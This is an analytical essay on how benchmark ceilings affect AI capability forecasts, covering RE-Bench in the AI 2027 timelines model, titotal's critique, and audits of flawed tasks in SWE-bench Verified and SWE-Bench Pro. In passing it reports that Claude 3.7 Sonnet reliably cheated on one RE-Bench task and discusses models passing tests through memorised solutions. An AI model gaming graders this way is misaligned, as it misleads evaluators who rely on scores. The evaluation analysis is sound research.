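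In its survey analysis, Epoch AI gave ceilings more attention. It noted that some forecasts for RE-Bench exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1.82, probably because the forecasters had not considered a maximum. It also considered whether faulty questions could explain why SWE-bench Verified scores had fallen short of the median forecast, comparing the highest score with the estimated error rate and with the share of problems that at least one model had solved. Epoch AI made these checks after the forecasts, but a forecaster could make them before fitting a curve.

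For FrontierMath, Epoch AI dealt with the ceiling by repairing the problems, and its capabilities index lists the old and new versions separately.

Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark has no answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. A wrong official answer can no longer cause a correct proof to fail, although the Lean version of a problem could differ from what mathematicians meant. The ceiling is still unknown because nobody can say in advance how many of the 68 problems can be settled within the budget.

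## The RE-Bench step of the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025 with a forecast of when AI systems would be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. One of the two models behind the forecast begins with RE-Bench, the research engineering benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, fitted an S-curve to the record scores with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, and projected that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026. The ceiling had little influence on the published forecast, because the simulation did not use the curve. The blogger titotal correctly objected that the ceiling was a guess and that a ceiling of 1.4 would have given no date at all.

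### What an RE-Bench score measures

METR built RE-Bench from seven open-ended machine-learning problems. In each one, a person or an AI agent starts with working code and tries to improve its result within a time limit. Two tasks reward a faster program, three a lower error and two a higher win rate (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). To average these results, METR puts them on one scale, where the starting code's result is 0 and the result of an expert's reference solution is 1.

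Suppose the starting program takes 300 seconds and the expert's version takes 100. On a simple linear scale, a program that takes 80 seconds scores (300 − 80)/(300 − 100) = 1.1. The ceiling is below 1.5, because a score of 1.5 would require the program to finish in zero seconds. If the fastest possible program takes 60 seconds, the ceiling is 1.2.

This ceiling comes from the task, not the grading. RE-Bench has no answer key, and nobody knows how fast the fastest possible program would be, but human results set a lower bound. METR tested 70 skilled engineers and researchers. With eight hours per task, the median score was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22. Taking the best of eight people's runs on each task gave 1.27, so the ceiling is at least that high.

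At the end of 2024, the best AI score was 0.61, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made 128 half-hour attempts at each task, and only the best counted. Binksmith and colleagues accepted this method in their survey because the human participants could also see their scores as they worked, and because the attempts cost less than paying people to reach the same score.

RE-Bench's automatic scoring can still go wrong, but its known faults raise scores rather than lower them. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks because of such faults. On one, agents could succeed by luck often enough that keeping the best of many attempts would have rewarded luck. On the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and METR had not found a way to make it attempt the task honestly. Both faults increase *a* in the misgrading equation, the chance that a grader accepts bad work, and cheating can even push a score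 above the best honest result.

### Four estimates of the ceiling

Forecasters have used or calculated at least four ceilings for RE-Bench, and the threshold of 1.5 that Lifland and Jurkovic chose is a different fraction of each.

| Ceiling | Where it comes from | 1.5 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Epoch AI's curve in *AI in 2030* | 100% |
| 1.67 | Average of the midpoints of the task estimates | 90% |
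| 1.82 | Average of the highest task estimates | 82% |
| 2.0 | Estimate with no time limit, and the central value in AI 2027 | 75% |

The first three figures appear to come from a single set of estimates. For each task, the benchmark's makers gave a range for the best score a person could reach in a week. The midpoints of these ranges average 1.67 and the upper ends average 1.82, so the lower ends must average about 1.51. This matches Epoch AI's description of its 1.5 as the low end of the estimated maximum. The figures 1.5 and 1.82 therefore differ mostly because they use opposite ends of the same experts' ranges.

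The result is that 1.5 is the ceiling in Epoch AI's forecast and the finish line in AI 2027's.

The midpoints behind this average also differ widely between tasks, from about 1.2 to 2.3, and four of the seven are below 1.5. An agent that reached the midpoint on those four would still need to average nearly 1.7 on the other three to score 1.5 overall. Reaching the threshold therefore depends on a few tasks with high ceilings.

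Lifland and Jurkovic's curve covers only five tasks, but their 1.67 is the average of the midpoints for all seven. Depending on which two estimates belong to the omitted tasks, the average for the remaining five could be from 1.41 to 1.83. They chose a threshold of 1.5 instead of 1.67 to be sure that it was achievable, but it would not be if the five-task average were below 1.5.

The ceiling also depends on the time limit. Binksmith and colleagues put the maximum score at around 1.5 to 1.8 for someone with a week and perhaps 2.0 for someone with unlimited time. Lifland and Jurkovic centred their ceiling on 2.0 but plotted the scores of agents that had 16 hours per task. An agent can try far more ideas in 16 hours than a person can, so the higher ceiling may be reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about how much agents gain from speed.

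### When the curve reaches 1.5

The forecast's target is a "superhuman coder". An AI company with such a system could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The "benchmarks and gaps" model estimates the date of this milestone by starting with the date when RE-Bench is saturated and adding the time needed to close seven gaps between RE-Bench and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. It also allows for AI speeding up AI research along the way, and for companies having better models internally than they have released.

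Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at a score of 1.5 because they thought the best human would average about that much with eight hours per task. That score is higher than about 95% of the human runs. For the curve, they fixed the floor at 0 and drew the ceiling at random from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The fit to the record scores gave a saturation date in 2026.

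The 80% band around the AI 2027 forecasters' RE-Bench curve reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling, and they warned that it did not cover all their uncertainty. Epoch AI's bands, by contrast, leave out uncertainty about the ceiling.

Lifland and Jurkovic also wrote that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the saturation date by around half a year. The saturation-date formula allows a check. On a curve with ceiling L and growth rate k, the time it takes to get from a score of s to a threshold of q is

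wait = (1/k) { ln[q/(L − q)] − ln[s/(L − s)] }.

Here s is 0.6, roughly the record at the end of 2024, and q is 1.5. With a ceiling of 2.0, a growth rate of 1.3 per year gives a date in mid-2026, in line with the timelines model's result. The middle column below uses that growth rate for every ceiling.

Refitting the curve would change k, however. Under a lower ceiling, a score of 0.6 is further up the S, where growth has slowed more, so the fit needs a higher k to match the same recent progress. The last column adjusts k so that all the curves pass through 0.6 with the same slope. This is a simple substitute for refitting each curve to all the records.

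| Ceiling | Months from 0.6 to 1.5, same growth rate | Months from 0.6 to 1.5, adjusted growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1.82 | 21 | 20 |
| 1.75 | 23 | 21 |
| 1.67 | 25 | 23 |
| 1.55 | 36 | 31 |
| 1.5 or less | no date | no date |

Lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.75 delays the forecast date by three to five months, and raising it to 2.25 brings the date forward by about two months. "Around half a year" is therefore the right order of magnitude near 2.0, though if anything a little too high. It does not hold for every change of 0.25, because lowering the ceiling from 1.75 to 1.5 leaves the forecast with no date.

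About 2% of draws from Lifland and Jurkovic's distribution fall below 1.5 and give no date. The average date is therefore undefined, but these draws have little effect on the median and the 80% interval. At a constant growth rate of 1.3, the interval runs from about April 2026 to the end of January 2027.

The centre of the distribution matters more than these few draws suggest. With the same standard deviation, 10% of draws would give no date if the distribution were centred on 1.82, and 25% would if it were centred on 1.67. An 80% interval leaves out the latest 10% of outcomes, so with a centre of 1.67 its upper end would have been "never". Lifland and Jurkovic chose 2.0, the estimate for unlimited time, which kept the possibility of no date almost entirely out of their chart.

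When the ceiling is near 2.0, an error in the growth rate k matters about as much as an error in the ceiling. If k were 20% lower, the curve would take four to five months longer to reach 1.5. Lowering the ceiling to 1.75 with k unchanged would cause about the same delay.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published the best-known criticism of the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal extracted the RE-Bench scores from the published chart and estimated the ceiling together with the rest of the curve. The fitted curve levelled off close to the record at the time, which would mean that AI had almost finished improving on RE-Bench. titotal did not believe this, but used the fit to show that scores from before the curve starts to level off cannot determine the ceiling, so the forecast's ceiling of 2.0 must have come from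 something other than the scores.

According to the critique, the forecast seemed insensitive to the ceiling because Lifland and Jurkovic had compared only ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, all well above the threshold of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve never reaches the threshold.

Eli Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the AI 2027 team. He argued that forecasters should set the ceiling at what seems to be the maximum achievable performance. He said a fit that levels off at 0.5 deserves no weight when the reference solutions score 1.0 and there are reasons to think much higher scores are possible. He accepted that the ceiling of 2.0 was a guess or estimate, but thought using it was better than having no fit.

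Lifland was right about the free fit. The human runs had already shown that a score of 1.27 was possible, and by the end of 2025 an AI system had scored 1.13. Those results are the kind of independent knowledge that Sandberg and colleagues recommend using.

A ceiling of 1.4 is harder to dismiss. It is above any score the human participants had achieved and only slightly below 1.51, the average of the low estimates for all seven tasks. For the five tasks in the curve, it could be close to the middle estimate. Lifland's reply justifies a ceiling well above 1, but it does not show that the ceiling is above 1.5, and the curve has a saturation date only if it is.

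### The simulation did not use the curve

titotal's more damaging discovery was in the code. The simulation never used the fitted curve. Instead, each forecaster had typed in a range of dates for RE-Bench saturation, and the program drew dates from that range.

| Source of the saturation date | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
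| Lifland, and the forecasters from FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |

Jurkovic's most likely dates were in the second half of 2025, before the fitted curve's interval began, while Lifland's range extends four years beyond that interval. The one reason they gave for departing from the curve was that METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. That would justify a slightly later date, but Jurkovic's range was mostly earlier.

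At first, titotal called the write-up false for leaving out these ranges, but they were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal corrected the article and apologised. The remaining complaint was that the write-up gave the impression that the curve fed into the model. Lifland agreed that it should have said more clearly that the forecasters had adjusted the dates for other reasons. He defended the adjustments because he thinks forecasters should be free to modify a formula's output when they know something the formula leaves out.

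titotal also argued that the RE-Bench step had no reason to exist. After saturation, the model continues with METR's time horizons, and measurements of those were already available in 2025. The forecasters could have started from the current time horizon instead of guessing what it would be on some future date.

The timelines model's own numbers support this. Lifland guessed that a system scoring 1.5 on RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about two and a half hours, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people that long. The best AI model in March 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Reaching two and a half hours would take 3.3 doublings, or about 15 months at the timelines model's central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. That gives a date of June 2026, close to the one from the S-curve, without assuming a ceiling. This is only a rough check because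 it depends on Lifland's guess of two and a half hours.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded much of this point. They liked titotal's comparison of the saturation dates with the time-horizon trend, and said it was plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model. The step was partly left over from a version they made before METR published its time-horizon paper. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding this and other mistakes, but did not accept that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

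### How far a ceiling error could reach the final forecast

The program did not use the curve, so the curve's ceiling could affect the published dates only by influencing the ranges that the forecasters entered. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" his range, but there is no way to calculate by how much.

If the simulation had used the curve, a delay in saturation would have delayed the final date by almost the same amount, because the model adds the gaps after saturation. The delay could grow a little if it pushed some of the remaining work past 2029, when the model assumes that growth in computing power slows. A ceiling of 1.67 instead of 2.0 would then have delayed the superhuman coder by about five to seven months.

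Lifland's median for the superhuman coder in this model was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. A shift of half a year is small compared with that interval and with the gaps, whose central estimates in Lifland's version add up to about three and a half years before any allowance for AI speeding up research. In May 2025, Lifland revised parts of the model, such as the treatment of diminishing returns in software research, and the median moved 15 months later, to March 2030. None of the changes he listed concerned the RE-Bench ceiling.

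A ceiling below 1.5 would have had a much larger effect, because every simulation run with such a ceiling would have stopped at the first milestone and never produced a superhuman coder. With ceilings centred on 1.67, this would have happened in a quarter of the runs. The result would have been absurd, because an AI system does not stop improving at programming when a few test programs cannot run any faster. A modeller who saw this would probably have lowered the threshold, for example to a fixed share of the ceiling.

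The ceiling did affect the simulation through a judgement about what a score of 1.5 means. Lifland reasoned that scores on these tasks have less room to rise above 1.5 than to fall below it, so an AI system with uneven skills can make up for a bad result on one task only by beating the best humans on more than half of the others. He therefore guessed that a system averaging 1.5 would match the best humans on eight-hour tasks 60% of the time, instead of 50%.

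Lifland used that guess to calculate the two and a half hours. METR had found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes the time horizon about five times shorter. Lifland estimated that going from 60% to 80% makes it about 3.5 times shorter, which reduces eight hours to roughly two and a half. If he had started from 50%, the result would have been 1.6 hours, about two-thirds of a doubling lower. The model's central doubling time at that stage was three months, so the ceiling moved the final date by about two months through its effect on the time horizon.

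### Forecasts and scores for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, Binksmith and colleagues asked survey respondents to predict the best RE-Bench score by 31 December 2025. The median answer was 1.1. According to Epoch AI's later analysis, the best score was 1.13, achieved by Gemini 3 Pro. That score is above the expert reference solution but below the top tenth of human runs.

The match is a little less exact than it looks, because the question was about all seven tasks but Gemini 3 Pro's score covers only five, and the tasks have very different ceilings. Epoch AI also notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the median forecast was too low.

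Other forecasts were more cautious. On the same question in Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), 16 forecasters arrived at 0.93. Pimpale and colleagues predicted 0.73 for January 2026 and a score of 1 around December 2026. AI reached a score of 1 about a year earlier than they expected, but within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033.

Their ceiling of 1.67 was not the main reason for the low forecast, because the ceiling makes little difference over a single year at these scores. If the curves in the last column of the earlier table start from 0.6 at the end of 2024, they reach between 1.17 and 1.25 a year later for ceilings from 1.67 to 2.25. The data probably caused more of the error. Pimpale and colleagues used METR's scores for eight models and warned that METR had not put much effort into getting the best performance out of them. They added that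 their method ignored the new reasoning models, which might bring faster progress. Lifland and Jurkovic had already called the forecast too conservative because of its data.

The ceiling would have mattered more for a higher threshold. Pimpale and colleagues' two predictions imply a growth rate of about 0.7 per year. A curve with that rate would reach 1.5 around mid-2029, three years later than the curve in AI 2027. Raising the slower curve's ceiling from 1.67 to 2.0 would remove only about one of those three years. The rest of the delay comes from its slower growth and lower starting point.

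### What the 2025 score implies for the 1.5 threshold

The 1.13 result allows a new estimate of when AI would reach 1.5. The logistic curves in the next table pass through 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 at the end of 2025.

| Ceiling | Growth rate per year | Date of reaching 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.0 | September 2026 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | October 2026 |
| 1.82 | 1.2 | November 2026 |
| 1.67 | 1.3 | February 2027 |
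| 1.5 | 1.5 | never |

All five curves fit the two scores perfectly, so the 2025 outcome did not help settle the argument about the ceiling. It was evidence against Jurkovic's earliest dates, since the record at the end of the year was still far from 1.5. Two scores are also too few to estimate a growth rate reliably, and the forecast dates would move by months if one of the untested models had scored 1.2.

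Metaculus forecasters expected a somewhat later date for the same threshold. In *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), the median of 13 forecasters in summer 2025 was 31 March 2027, with the middle half of their probability between September 2026 and October 2027. They gave less than a 1% chance to a date after 2029, so they considered a ceiling below 1.5 very unlikely.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page has some results for 2026 models, but it counts each attempt in METR's time-horizon data as a success or a failure instead of giving a normalised score. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%. METR bases the pass mark on the average score of the human participants, who had eight hours. An agent can therefore pass every task by slightly beating the participants' average, with a normalised score far below 1.5.

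RE-Bench is nearly saturated by this measure, since the 97% success rate is close to the maximum of 100%. Scores on the original scale might still be far below their ceiling. Converting a continuous score to pass or fail replaces an unknown ceiling with a known one, but it discards information about how far above the pass mark an agent scored. The 97% success rate is therefore not enough to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 reached AI 2027's threshold.

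### What replaced the RE-Bench step

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a new timelines model without the RE-Bench step. The new model starts from METR's time horizons and estimates how they will grow as companies add computing power and as AI takes over more of the research. Its median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the earlier models. The group attributed most of the change to a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, so the later date is not a correction for the RE-Bench ceiling.

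Time horizons have no maximum, so the new model does not need a ceiling for its main trend. Grading errors can still affect it because faulty tasks lower the measured horizons. The forecasters also still have to choose an endpoint, which is now the time horizon at which AI could take over all of a company's coding.

The choice of finish line can matter more than the RE-Bench ceiling did. In the simpler of the two original models, which also relied on time horizons, Lifland's central estimate for the finish line was 10 years of human work and Jurkovic's was six weeks. These estimates differ by a factor of about 80, or a little over six doublings, which at 4.5 months per doubling moves the forecast date by more than two years. Replacing a ceiling of 2.0 with 1.67 would have moved the RE-Bench date by about half a year.

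## SWE-bench: audited ceilings compared with the scores that followed

Engineers have checked many of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, whereas nobody could check the ceiling of RE-Bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that implies a ceiling of about 84%, just above the record at the time of 80.9%. Five months later, a model scored 96.0%. The flaws in the tasks were real, but most of them did not stop the strongest models from passing.

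### How hidden tests mark a fix

Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or request) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. After the model edits the code, the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The others passed before and are run again to check that the model's changes broke nothing else. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

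The original developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI calls such a test narrow and gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for diagrams that take account of type hints. The developer who resolved it added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

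A wide test checks for behavior the task doesn't specify. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a function that misses a root of certain equations. The original developer fixed that issue and two others together, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a correct fix can also fail the tests when testers cannot set up the project's software environment reliably.

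OpenAI had tried to filter out all these problems in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified.

### A survey forecast that was too high

The survey whose median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right also asked respondents to predict the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025. The median prediction was 88%, seven points above the actual 80.9%.

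Epoch AI looked at the reasons forecasters gave for their answers. Some thought that coding suited the new reasoning models especially well, or that AI companies would tune their models for such a prominent benchmark. Others argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve, and predicted a score close to saturation, which they put at around 90%. Some forecasters had started from an outdated record of 55% instead of o3's 71.7%, but that should have made their forecasts lower, not higher.

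Epoch AI's analyst found these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. He doubted that flawed tasks had capped scores at 80%. Separate analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%, and at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks in Epoch AI's own runs. He suggested that models might still fail some problems, or that the shortfall was due to chance.

Chance in the timing of model releases could plausibly explain it, since a much stronger model appeared about three months after the deadline. Random variation in the scoring is too small to do so, because a score of 81% on 500 tasks has a standard error of less than 2 points.

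The 87% figure is useful evidence against a ceiling of 80%, but, like the pooled results on FrontierMath, it isn't an estimate of the ceiling. It also depends on the program that ran the models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a major upgrade of that program in February 2026 improved scores significantly. The models may therefore have been capable of solving some of the remaining 13%.

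### Fitted curves that levelled off below 80%

A commenter on an internet forum had tried to estimate the ceiling by fitting two kinds of S-curve, logistic and cumulative normal, to scores from four rankings, with the ceiling as a free parameter. All the curves levelled off below 80%.

The commenter did not believe that more than a fifth of the tasks were unsolvable. They thought it more likely that progress was slowing, which would make the fitted ceilings too low. A reply cited Epoch AI's estimated error rate of 5 to 10% as evidence that the tasks were mostly sound.

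Later scores showed that the commenter was right to distrust the fitted ceilings. But the low ceilings were also weak evidence of a slowdown, because S-curves whose ceiling is estimated from the data tend to level off too early even when progress is steady.

The commenter also proposed a way to detect a real slowdown. The time people need for SWE-bench Verified tasks seems to follow a log-normal distribution, so the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. If the length of task that models can handle grows exponentially, models move along that bell curve at a constant speed, and their scores should follow a symmetric S-curve. A forecaster could fit such a curve to the early scores and check whether later scores fall below it. But flawed tasks would also pull later scores below the curve, so the method would need a known ceiling or several benchmarks with different faults. The commenter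 expected any single benchmark to give a weak signal and suggested combining several.

In April 2026, apparently the same person applied a related method to a new record of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, in a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. The method converts scores into time horizons, and it gave a 50% horizon of 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. They had never published it because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100%, and as long as they didn't know where, the horizons "could really be anything". They had not been sure that 93.9% was even possible.

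Such conversions depend heavily on the ceiling, which is unknown. With a ceiling of 100%, the rise from Opus 4.6's 80.8% to 93.9% is a gain of 1.3 on the log-odds scale. With a ceiling of 97%, the gain is 1.8, and with a ceiling of 95%, it is 2.7, more than twice the gain at 100%.

### What OpenAI's reviewers found

OpenAI began its audit because the record score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

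| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no correct fix could pass any of them and the other 418 tasks were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The record was less than three points below that, so grading seemed to explain the slowdown.

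The calculation assumes that every flawed task is a lost mark. OpenAI did not go that far. It described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and wrote that narrow tests reject many correct fixes, not all of them. Let f be the share of flawed tasks and c the average chance that a correct fix passes one. The ceiling is then

L = 1 − f(1 − c).

The audit measured f at 16.4% but did not measure c. The ceiling is 87.7% if c is 25%, 91.8% if c is 50% and 95.9% if c is 75%.

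OpenAI's own article contained a hint that c was well above zero. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. Adding those 31 to the 418 sound tasks already raises the ceiling to almost 90%.

The calculation also assumes that the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests must accept at least one kind of fix. But a narrow test could accept o3's fix and reject an equally good one from another model. Auditing only one model's failures saves a lot of work, but it misses such faults, which would lower the ceiling for other models.

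Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10% errors corresponds to 25 to 50 tasks, far fewer than 82. If that range described lost marks instead of flawed tasks, it would agree with OpenAI's count for a c between about 40% and 70%. The 87% figure also suggests that models passed some flawed tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, so about 63 were unsolved, fewer than 82 even if all of them were flawed.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of how often the tests are too strict. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues. The grader had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the 95% interval reaches about 19%, so this result alone does not rule out OpenAI's count. Maintainers may also have judged validity more strictly, since METR's main finding was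 that they would reject many patches that pass the tests.

### Hard and soft ceilings

Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, averaged over five runs. R&D World (2026) lists three more Claude models at 88.6% to 95.5% in June, and in July Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, also averaged over five runs. The last column of the next table shows the fewest flawed tasks each model could have passed. It assumes that as many of the model's failures as possible were on flawed tasks.

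| Model | Score | Tasks failed | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 95.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 of 82 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51.5 of 82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 25 | 57 of 82 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 22.5 | 59.5 of 82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 20 | 62 of 82 |

Opus 5 must have passed at least 76% of the flawed tasks, and more if it failed any sound ones. Its score is also slightly above 95%, the highest ceiling Epoch AI's error estimate would imply if every error lost the model a mark.

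The 84% figure was therefore a soft ceiling, which models can exceed by matching what the grader requires. A hard ceiling comes from tasks that no submission can pass, such as one whose test needs internet access that the evaluator has blocked. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. Including them could have lowered a model's score by at most 3.2 points. Even these tasks are not permanently unsolvable, since models had solved 11 of them on another set-up.

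SWE-bench's hard ceiling is close to 100%, however narrow the tests are. Every task comes with the original developer's fix, which passes the hidden tests when the environment works, so at least one passing submission exists for every task.

A soft ceiling limits scores less when a model can more easily match the detail the grader expects. FrontierMath's faulty answer keys limited scores firmly because a model was unlikely to give the same wrong answer. The missing details in SWE-bench are usually function names or extra features. A good programmer can sometimes guess these from the surrounding code, and the original names and features have been public for years.

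The instructions to the model can also change the ceiling. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests, because the project's original tests will grade the result. Without that warning, a model might make a reasonable change, such as renaming a function and updating the visible tests to match, and then fail the hidden tests.

GPT-5.2's results on the flawed tasks also help explain the puzzle of the survey forecast. If it scored about 80%, close to the record at the time, it failed 100 tasks, of which 51 were flawed and 49 were sound. Flawed tests and the model's mistakes then each lowered its score by about ten points. On the sound tasks alone it would have scored 88%, the same as the median forecast for the whole benchmark. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that each side of the dispute was only partly right, since grading errors lowered the scores and the models also failed many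 sound tasks.

### How models pass flawed tasks

A model can exceed a soft ceiling by using memorized solutions. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, so a model's training data may include the original fix, a problem known as contamination. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 had the missing detail from elsewhere, since its written reasoning on the task mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

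OpenAI then searched systematically for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 tried different prompts to draw out details that a model could give only if it had seen the task. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

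This shows that models have memorised some of the tasks, but not how much memorisation adds to their scores. Anthropic tried to measure that for Mythos Preview. An AI auditor compared each submitted patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the fix, based on signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible. Anthropic then recalculated the scores at many probability cut-offs, each time removing every problem on which the auditor had flagged any of the models.

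Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on the full SWE-bench Verified. At Anthropic's reference cut-off, which removed 8 to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points on any benchmark. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, although it found signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems.

That is good evidence about the lead but weaker evidence about the ceiling. Mythos Preview's score stayed roughly the same after the filter. If the filter removed 8% of SWE-bench Verified (40 tasks), and all 40 were flawed, 42 of the remaining 460 tasks were flawed. A model that failed all 42 would score at most 91%, so Mythos Preview must have passed some flawed tasks without obvious copying. But if the filter removed 15% (75 tasks), it could have removed nearly all the flawed ones, and the result would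 not be evidence of how models pass them.

The auditor is also least likely to notice when a model has remembered only a function name, which is the kind of memory that matters most here because it can be enough to pass a narrow test. The model can write the rest of the code itself, so the patch looks very different from one that copies the original fix.

A model could also match the expected detail without having seen it. The name `get_annotation` is an obvious choice for a function that gets annotations, especially if similar functions in the project have similar names. Luck is unlikely to explain much, because Anthropic averaged its scores over five runs. If models had guessed right half the time, they would have passed about 41 of the 82 flawed tasks on average, not 62. A model that reliably infers the right name from the project's conventions is using a real programming skill, although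 the task description doesn't ask for it.

Anthropic found that Opus 5, at its higher effort settings, tended to change more than a task required. This lowered its score on FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalises unrequested changes, but it could help the model pass a SWE-bench task whose tests also cover two neighbouring bugs.

The remaining possibility is that reviewers wrongly judged some tasks to be nearly impossible. They had to decide whether a test would reject correct fixes, which is easier to establish than how often a skilled programmer would fail it. This overlaps with the previous explanation because, if the surrounding code makes one name the natural choice, the task is harder than it should be but still solvable.

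The published results are not detailed enough to divide the 62 tasks among these explanations. A more direct test would change the expected details. For SWE-bench, an evaluator could replace each hidden function name with an equally natural one, and a model that depended on memory would keep using the old name. Anthropic ran a similar test on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, by altering 100 questions or images so that the correct answers changed. Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the altered questions, so they were not relying much on memory.

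Improved programming ability must explain part of the rise. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the log-odds rose by 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified, 1.1 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro and 1.4 on a version with screenshots. Anthropic also saw gains on internal benchmarks that are in no training data. If the rise on SWE-bench Verified had come mainly from remembering hidden details in its 82 flawed tasks, similar gains elsewhere would be surprising.

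### The same comparison on SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them in its public set. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that GPT-5 had the highest score when the benchmark launched, 23.3%. Eight months after the launch, the record was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each flagged task before a researcher made the final decision, and together they judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

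Subtracting that from 100% gives a ceiling of 70%, but the same article reports the record of 80.3%. The discrepancy arises partly because OpenAI's count of "broken" tasks also includes those whose tests check too little, so that incomplete fixes pass. Such tests raise *a* in the misgrading equation, the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and do not lower the ceiling.

The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Leaving those tasks out brings the results of the two reviews much closer together.

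| Review | Broken tasks | Broken, without tests that check too little | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 170 | 77% |
| Software engineers | 249 | 180 | 75% |

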